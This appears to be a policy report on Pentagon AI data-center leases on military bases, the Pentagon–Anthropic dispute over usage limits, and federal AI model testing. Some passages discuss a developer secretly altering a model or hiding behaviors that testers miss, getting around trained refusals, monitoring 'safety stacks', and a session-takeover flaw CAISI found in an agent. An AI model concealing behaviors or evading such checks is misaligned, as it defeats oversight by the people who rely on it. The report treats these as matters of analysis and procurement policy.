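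GAO also doubted that the services had charged enough. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a consultant valued one lease at $1,274,000 a year, and the Air Force accepted $318,000. The Air Force argued that a fair price is whatever a willing buyer pays in a competitive market, but it had negotiated with only one party. The Army did better by choosing Carlyle and CyrusOne through a competition, but it has since been negotiating exclusively with each of them. It told Truthout that these talks cover "specific lease economics", which presumably include how much computing it will receive.

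### How much computing the land would buy

The Army has not announced a rent, so the prices here are hypothetical. Suppose it charged $5,000 an acre each year at Fort Bliss and took its rent in computing worth $3 per chip-hour (one AI chip for one hour). There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

- Rent: 1,384 acres × $5,000 = $6.92 million a year
- One chip running nonstop: $3 × 8,760 = $26,280 a year
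- Computing: $6.92 million ÷ $26,280 ≈ 263 chips

xAI's Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip in 2025. At that rate, 263 chips would draw 0.4 megawatts, or 0.4 percent of the first phase at Fort Bliss, which is hardly a "key portion." The $500,000 that a lease may commit the Pentagon to pay would add only 19 more chips.

An Army Corps of Engineers appraisal put the annual value of 256 acres for a wastewater plant at Eglin even lower, at $513,000, or about $2,004 an acre. The appraisal is more than 15 years old and the land is in Florida, but it at least shows how the government has priced spare land on a base. The table compares it with other assumptions.

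| What the Army charges for | Price of a chip-hour | Rent per year | Chips running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land at $2,004 an acre | $3 | $2.77 million | 106 |
| Land at $5,000 an acre | $3 | $6.92 million | 263 |
| Land at $5,000 an acre | $9, in a guarded hall with cleared staff | $6.92 million | 88 |
| Room for 3 gigawatts, at $50,000 a megawatt | $3 | $150 million | 5,708 |

The last row is based on the site's value as a place where a developer can get permission to run 3 gigawatts, which is much rarer than empty desert. This valuation yields over 50 times as many chips as the Eglin appraisal. There is a case for it, since developers elsewhere struggle to find power and face local opposition. Carlyle could answer that the Army isn't supplying any power. Under the March plan, the developers must build their own power and water systems, as DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build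 commercial data centers* reported, so they would be paying rent on something they had built themselves.

A guarded perimeter makes the land more valuable to some tenants, and the Army could charge them for it. But the Army's own portion would cost more to build and staff than an ordinary data hall, and the developer would want credit for the difference. In the table, tripling the price of a chip-hour cuts the Army's computing by two-thirds.

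A tenth of the first phase would give the Army about 6,700 chips, worth roughly $175 million a year, or $127,000 per acre. If Carlyle agrees to anything like this, it must value the site for more than the land, probably for the speed and certainty of building on a base. If it doesn't agree, the Army will have committed 1,384 acres for 50 years in return for a small amount of computing.

The lease also has to account for falling computing prices. A promise of 263 of today's chips would be worth little in ten years. If the developer instead promised $6.92 million of computing a year at that year's market prices, the government would get more computing as chips improved. The parties would then have to agree on how to determine the market price. Using the developer's list price would favor the developer, because large customers normally pay less.

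Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, fears that developers will get a "sweetheart deal" well below the market rate for data center space. The Army is leasing bare land and the developer pays for the building, so the rate for finished space is the wrong comparison. His suspicion is still reasonable if the Army's appraisal leaves out the value of the permission to build. The Army answered in Truthout that taxpayers gain through "massive cost avoidance", which is true only to the extent that the Army would otherwise have bought the same computing. Analysts quoted in CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission* say that in-kind rent is harder to value than a stream of cash, and auditors will have the same difficulty as investors.

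### Cash, electricity or computing

The Air Force handles leases of its land for AI data centers separately from agreements to use their computing. In October 2025 it offered land at five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia. Its FAQ, *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers*, says the data centers will mainly serve commercial customers and that the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any use of them by its own units. A unit that wanted computing would negotiate a separate agreement. The FAQ allows cash or in-kind rent, which it says could support gyms and chapels, among other things. In April 2026 the Air Force offered 4,700 acres at three Alaskan bases and asked for cash, CoStar reported.

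The Air Force's plan looks less ambitious than the Army's, but it is easier to supervise. The Air Force can compare cash offers, and if it needs computing, it can choose a supplier with suitable chips and clearances, which may not be the company renting its land. But Congress must first release the rent and then pay for the computing. The Army would get its computing sooner, but from a supplier it had chosen partly for its ability to finance a building.

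The Air Force told bidders that a lease may last more than 50 years if this benefits national defense or the public interest, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases*.

By November 2026 the Army was offering land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, which it had already advertised in January, and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. The Army prefers a power plant with a data center and will consider a power plant alone, but "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered", according to the notice quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and that proposals are due by January 18, 2027.

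The Army evidently wants electricity from these leases at least as much as computing. It requires each site to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to manage without outside supplies for at least three months, and a private power plant on the base would help. Electricity is also a simpler form of rent than computing. A megawatt-hour is the same from any supplier and doesn't become obsolete, and the Army can check how much it receives by reading a meter, which doesn't require a security clearance.

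The Energy Department leases land under other laws, so the limits in section 2667 don't apply to it. The four sites it has offered to data center developers are Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Savannah River Site and Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) traces the department's power to lease these sites to the Atomic Energy Act and the law that created the department. Before granting a lease, the department must consider its own need for the land, the environmental effects, and the interests of nearby communities and tribes.

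Doran and colleagues, who are lawyers at Perkins Coie, warn that building on federal land may take longer than the industry can wait. The warning is plausible because a data center and its power plant each need their own permits, though law firms do earn fees from complicated projects. They also explain that an agency buying computing from such a data center must follow the ordinary purchasing rules. An Energy Department lease therefore doesn't by itself give the department any computing. The department would have to negotiate for capacity as part of the rent or buy it like any other customer.

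### Conditions on security and testing

An executive order that President Biden signed on January 14, 2025 told the Pentagon and the Energy Department to lease federal sites for frontier AI data centers, with enough new clean power to run them. Under the order, which was in effect for six months, leaseholders would have had to follow security guidelines for their buildings, equipment and model weights. A leaseholder that developed or ran models at the site would also have had to make an agreement that let the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, help evaluate the models' risks to national security.

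President Trump revoked that order in July 2025, as DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* noted, and issued his own, which kept the idea of leasing federal land. His order directed the Pentagon to find suitable sites on its bases and lease them competitively to projects with at least 100 megawatts of capacity, taking security and troop protection into account. It dropped the requirements to use clean power, evaluate models and protect model weights.

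The change fits the purpose of the new order, which was to build faster. Each extra condition gives a developer a reason to build elsewhere, which is easy around El Paso. Meta is building a $10 billion data center in the city, and Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion campus across the state line in New Mexico. Neither is on a military base. But the government also gave up an unusual opportunity to make developers submit models for testing. As a landlord, it can ask for almost anything before a tenant moves in, and it has few other ways to require testing.

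The Army could still ask for security or testing conditions in its leases. Section 2667 lets the secretary set any terms the secretary thinks will "promote the national defense" or be "in the public interest", and Trump's order doesn't forbid such conditions. The January notice asked bidders for a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply chain risks. Such a plan protects the site, but Biden's order would also have sent experts to examine what ran there.

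Any such condition would have to bind the AI developer, which may not be the company leasing the land. Carlyle and CyrusOne build data centers and don't train frontier models. If Carlyle rented a hall at Fort Bliss to an AI developer, the developer would have no contract with the Army. The Army would have to require Carlyle to put the condition in every sublease, and would need a way to enforce it against a tenant that refused to comply, such as cutting off access to the site.

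The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a broader exchange called special compute zones. The government would speed up permits and help with power for very large AI clusters, and the companies would commit to stronger security in return. The trade is sensible in principle, since developers probably need government help against the strongest attackers anyway, but it works only if the help outweighs the burden of the commitments. Federal land may become more attractive as local opposition grows. In the 2026 midterms, voters approved nearly all the ballot measures to restrict data centers, In These Times reported. Developers that can't get local permission may be willing to accept inspections in order to build on a military base.

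### Secret work beside paying tenants

The Army has not said whether it would run classified workloads at Fort Bliss. Officials have mentioned using the site for drone warfare and targeting, but also for a database of soldiers' pay, which needs protection but not a classified network. If the Army wants to run classified work there, its portion of the site will have to meet the same standards as any other secure hall, and the developer will need a facility clearance or a contractor that has one.

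Sharing the site creates other difficulties. Commercial tenants want to send in technicians at short notice and bring customers to visit. The two sides may share power and cooling systems, so a fault or an attack on the commercial side could shut down the military one. The Air Force's solution is to move the base fence, where feasible, so that the data center's workers don't have to pass through base security. This keeps strangers off the base, but it leaves the data center outside the guarded perimeter that was one of the reasons for choosing the site.

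Escobar's letter to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll raised concerns about physical security. Army representatives had told her that they had not finished their antiterrorism and force protection assessments, although they had already chosen a site right beside the fence and close to homes. She asked for a classified briefing. Commercial data centers have already been targets. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to a Guardian report cited in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026). A base fence doesn't stop drones, and an enemy might consider a commercial data center a better target if part of it belonged to the Army.

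Escobar also wanted the project farther from residents. The Army had told her that sites deeper inside the base would interfere with training and testing, which she found hard to believe because the base is larger than Rhode Island. The Army would need to show which exercises each alternative site would disrupt. Maj. Gen. Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, had argued that servers so important to the military belong on a base where soldiers can protect them, but that argument supports a site in the interior better than one at the edge.

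Escobar also objected to the timetable. An environmental review requires knowing where the power and water will come from, but the Army said those details were too preliminary to discuss. Despite the March plan, officials were still deciding in late April whether El Paso Electric or an independent company would build the power plant, which would most likely burn natural gas. They said the site would be "water neutral" but did not explain how. At Dugway, the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a tribe with 134 enrolled members, fears that the data center would drain or contaminate its only water source. The Army says it will design the systems there to limit the strain on public utilities.

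Two congressional proposals in 2026 would have limited Chinese-made equipment in defense-related data centers. In Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026), a senior Army official warned that the limits could drive investors away because American factories don't yet make some of the necessary components. The official spoke anonymously, and the Army wants the data centers built. Lawmakers could allow for the shortage by immediately banning Chinese equipment that handles data or can receive remote commands, while giving companies more time to replace simpler parts.

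The House Appropriations Committee added language to its 2027 defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Outleasing and Enhanced Use Leases* says members of Congress may also help find developers and promote projects, so Congress is not a disinterested overseer of these leases.

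*Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026), proposed by a California congressman, would require the defense secretary to make a certification before the Pentagon signed any agreement for a data center on its land. The certification would cover, among other things, whether the Pentagon is considering a "kick out" clause that it could use if the secretary found an unacceptable risk to military readiness or national security, or harm to the surrounding communities. Such a clause would restore some of the power to revoke that the services have usually given up, and lenders would object to it for the same reason as before. They might accept a clause that required the Army to repay the developer's debt first, but on a project that had cost billions of dollars, the Army might never be able to afford to use it.

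## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, although its Claude models were then running on the military's classified networks. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts government purchases from the company. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits from its usage policy, which governs what customers may do with its models. Two federal courts have since ruled on Hegseth's decision under different laws and reached opposite results.

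### How the talks broke down

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

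The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the commercial one. For example, it allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft language from December until early March.

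While the Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated, Hegseth extended the demand to all contracts for AI services. His January 9 memo gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that he also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That wording could cover a model's built-in refusals as well as its contract terms.

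Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

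The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 the company received the official notices, and Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

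### The Pentagon's case

For the Pentagon, the dispute is about who sets military policy. The president commands the armed forces, Congress passes the laws that limit them, and voters can remove both. If a supplier could forbid a lawful operation, its executives would be making a decision that belongs to elected officials. Toh and Mullins report that Michael said no single company should control "the rules and the policies of the United States military". Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that officials also argued the two limits were unnecessary because laws or military policies already covered them.

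Commanders also need to know in advance that a system will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December that the officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive, talking with another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

Officials then worried about what the company might do to later versions. A model is a "black box" because nobody can read its future behavior from its weights, so a customer has to trust the developer. The government told the court it feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect the company's own moral and policy views. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects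 to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular operations, and he had told officials it did not object to the one Michael mentioned. In the company's view, its limit on weapons reflects what Claude can safely do. After training and testing Claude, it had concluded that the model could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences.

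Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance of Americans that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the current rules. A team of analysts can follow a limited number of people, but a model could piece together scattered records about millions. If this is legal only because it was impossible when Congress wrote the rules, a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. Anthropic also feared that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

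Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it found the limits unacceptable. The company also says it had no way to interfere with an operation. Once Claude is on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update Claude, the company must supply a whole new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

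The government no longer disputes those technical facts and told the court that real-time access was not its true concern. The remaining disagreement is about future versions. Testers can try only a finite number of prompts, so they could miss a behavior that a developer had deliberately hidden. The government conceded that this is true of any developer's model, but officials said they could no longer trust Anthropic.

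### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks through foreign-made equipment. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from a 2018 law that lets the head of any agency exclude a supplier of information technology. Its definition covers "any person", not just an adversary.

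Companies challenge designations under the first law in a district court, but must challenge those under the second directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In her view, section 3252 covers covert sabotage, and a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

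Lin also found procedural errors. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. He said a reorganization had given his office that job. Hegseth told Congress that milder measures were not available but did not discuss any. Lin treated Michael's "very close" email as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

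The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the government's judgment and on April 8 refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon got AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported that the Pentagon reconsidered that designation in early June and kept it.

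On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He held that Hegseth had acted within his powers under the 2018 law and the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

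The two courts differed most over whether the government needs reason to suspect bad intent. Lin thought it did under the 2010 law. Katsas suggested at the hearing that an unpredictable model was a concern in itself, because it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that his reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint about the uncertainty for other contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

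Neither ruling cancels the other, because they concern separate designations. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Lin ruled against Trump's order to other agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

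### Moving the work off Claude

On September 10, 2026, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the military's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 90% figure is one official's estimate. Work on Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had moved months earlier. The 180-day period set in March had already ended when Michael spoke.

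In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was "far from clear" that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology. But the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude are from March, which makes them weak evidence of whether Michael met his September target.

Replacing a model takes time even when good alternatives exist. Officials have to approve the new model for secret data and test it, and users have to rework the instructions and software they built around the old one. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind its competitors. He now wants several models available at once.

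He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, though he had an obvious interest in saying the change had gone well. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. But the official attributed this to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, and did not compare the models themselves. ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on that platform on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). GenAI.mil handles only unclassified data, so their arrival is little evidence about the move on classified systems.

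The Pentagon had lost an AI supplier over military uses before. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the program that produced the targeting system, after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. Having several models protects the Pentagon from another refusal. It also makes refusing less effective, since a company that insists on a limit can expect a competitor to take the contract. But the Pentagon still depends on Palantir, whose platform the models run on and which would probably be much harder to replace.

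Some national security agencies still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. Lin's ruling cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually capable in cybersecurity.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post on February 27. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for any lawful purpose. The agreement refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI says these apply "as they exist today".

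Users organized a boycott, and hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On March 2, Altman announced another term, which bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic spying on Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

OpenAI's surveillance clause resembles Anthropic's in wording, but Tillipman thinks the main difference is who interprets it. Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions in the contract, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws that the government interprets first, and often alone. The word "intentionally" is also open to dispute. If an analyst asked a model to map a foreign network and the answer included details about Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not intended to monitor them.

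Less is known about Pentagon contracts with xAI and Google. Canadian Lawyer reported that xAI, like OpenAI, had accepted the Pentagon's demand, and Lawfare reported that Grok now runs on classified Pentagon networks. Altman, who was not a neutral judge of xAI, had predicted that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Google made a deal for classified work in April. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's newer agreements appear to give the department more control over how it uses the models. Since Hegseth's memo applies to every AI contract, neither company could easily have kept a restriction like Anthropic's.

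The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received one document that called for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the clause appeared in an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not contain it.

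The evidence conflicts on whether the document was the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew that statement hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had proposed the clause.

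Similar terms may spread beyond the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing government work because of a supplier's policies.

### Who can check each kind of limit

A company can limit the military's use of its model through a contract, through the software, or by having its own cleared staff present. On a classified network, the government controls most of the evidence of whether these limits work.

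| Kind of limit | What it can do | Who can check it on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Give the company grounds to complain or end the contract | Pentagon officials and cleared government investigators |
| Refusals trained into the model | Stop some uses as they happen | The Pentagon, by testing the installed copy |
| Monitoring software | Record or block suspicious requests | Whoever can see its records and change its settings |
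| Cleared company staff | Notice a problem and object | Those staff, within what officials let them see |

Anthropic's two prohibitions were only contract terms. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could have complained about a violation only afterward, if it learned of one at all. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money later. Many of the AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the main purchasing rules that give a supplier only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches the military through Palantir, some of the terms may instead be in the developer's contract with Palantir.

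A company can also threaten to withdraw its model, but withdrawal would not undo past uses and may not be possible in wartime. According to Tillipman, The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Refusals that a developer trains into a model are part of its weights, so they work without any connection to the company. The Pentagon can measure them by prompting the model and counting how often it refuses. The developer can run the same test on its own copy, but not with secret prompts, and it would not know whether the military had found a way around the refusals.

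Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but the scores are of no use to Anthropic because it cannot see them, and the software cannot block anything. OpenAI says it has kept more control by providing its models only through the cloud and running a "safety stack", which includes classifiers it can update. The stack could stop a prohibited use as it happens. But OpenAI has also agreed to any lawful use, and Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the software blocked something legal. Altman told employees he hoped the government would want the best models "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that the arrangement depends partly on the Pentagon's willingness to tolerate the safety stack.

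OpenAI also says that cleared personnel are involved. As at Los Alamos, they see only what officials decide they need to know, so the Pentagon has considerable influence over who monitors it. An engineer who saw a forbidden use could report it to an inspector general but could not describe the details to an uncleared executive. Altman told staff that the company would offer technical expertise but said, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

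### Compelling a company to supply

Hegseth threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act, which lets officials give a government order a priority rating. A company that can fill a rated order must generally do so before serving other customers. The company passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order for missiles can also speed up delivery of the chips inside them. The president may also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Willfully violating the Act is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, but the Act protects companies from lawsuits by customers whose orders were delayed as a result of complying.

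Computing capacity fits this system fairly well. Cloud companies already sell time on AI chips, and a rated order for a month's use of 10,000 chips would resemble an order for steel. Officials would have to send the order to whoever controls the machines, which for OpenAI or Anthropic is often a cloud company. They would also need the chips to be in a building approved for secret data, which a priority rating does not provide.

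It is less clear that the Act lets the government demand a changed model. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less would be a new product that it does not supply. The government's best answer would be that it needed no retraining. The two limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, so officials could have ordered the same weights without them.

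Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation objected to using such powers to settle a contract dispute. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, he wrote that the government is not supposed to use them to impose terms a supplier has already rejected. Lin saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier may be both indispensable and unreliable. Hegseth chose the designation, so neither court had to decide how far the Act extends.

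Most of the Act's powers are temporary. In 2018 Congress extended them to September 30, 2025, so any order after that date depends on a later extension.

### Pledging capacity in advance

The military gets emergency use of private airliners mostly by agreement. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, American airlines pledge aircraft and crews that the Pentagon can call up in a crisis. In return, the airlines get preference for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business. They keep their planes and employ the crews, while the military directs the missions. In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines to help evacuate people from Afghanistan. The planes carried evacuees onward from bases in other countries and did not fly into Kabul.

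Cloud companies could pledge computing in much the same way. Both sides would agree on the price, the notice period and the amount of capacity before a crisis, while the companies could still refuse. But unlike an airliner, which can carry soldiers with little preparation, an ordinary data hall cannot take secret data at a day's notice. The pledged machines would have to be in approved buildings with cleared staff already in place, which is expensive if the machines do commercial work most of the time.

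The peacetime business would also have to be valuable enough to attract companies. Military charters matter a lot to some airlines, but Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, and much more in other sales, to keep its two limits. An airline knows roughly what the Pentagon will do with a borrowed plane, while a company that pledged a general-purpose model would still have to agree with the Pentagon on its permitted uses, the issue over which the talks failed in February.

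## Who may test the models, and with what authority

Testers can miss a fault that somebody has deliberately hidden in a model, as the government argued in court against Anthropic, so it matters who does the testing, how closely they may look and what they can do about a bad result. American agencies do two kinds of AI testing. Capability testing is meant to show whether a company's model could help its users, whoever they are, build a weapon or break into a network. Field testing is meant to show whether the version officials run on their own secret networks is good enough for their work. A model could pass the first and fail the second if, for example, it refused to discuss nerve agents with a stranger but misread a satellite photograph for an analyst.

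### What CAISI can do

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads the government's unclassified capability testing. In fall 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's remit as "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISSI also examines foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

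CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

The agreements let CAISI examine a model before release and again afterward. Developers may also supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A tester who gets only refusals can see that the safeguards work but can't tell what information the model could provide without them. Anyone who stole the weights or found a way around the refusals could get that information, so testing the version with reduced or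 no safeguards gives a better estimate of the worst case.

CAISI's testing is voluntary for developers, and the terms are not public. Outsiders don't know how long CAISI has to test a model, whether it ever holds the weights, or how easily a developer can withdraw. The terms can also change with the president. In 2024, NIST linked the first two agreements to President Biden's executive order on AI, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

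If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and other agencies, but it can't order a delay. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The repair was easy, so the case doesn't show what a company would do if the only remedy were to withhold a model it had spent months training.

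CAISI also relies on companies to build some of its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells testing services to governments and businesses, published DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI. The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

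Meta, which builds AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. If CAISI had hired Scale under an ordinary contract, officials would have had to consider whether that stake impaired the company's objectivity. But the two are working under a joint research agreement rather than a purchase contract, so the federal purchasing rules on organizational conflicts of interest don't apply. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself. That division of labor is sensible as long as CAISI has enough experts to notice a badly chosen question.

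### A secret threshold

The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a large part in capability testing. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Fortune (2026) reported that its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures how well they can hack. Developers may ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to a group of "trusted partners", whom they help to select. The order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

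The threshold for a covered model is classified too, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Secrecy makes sense because foreign governments would learn from a published threshold which hacking skills the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. But a small company can't judge in advance whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats competitors alike.

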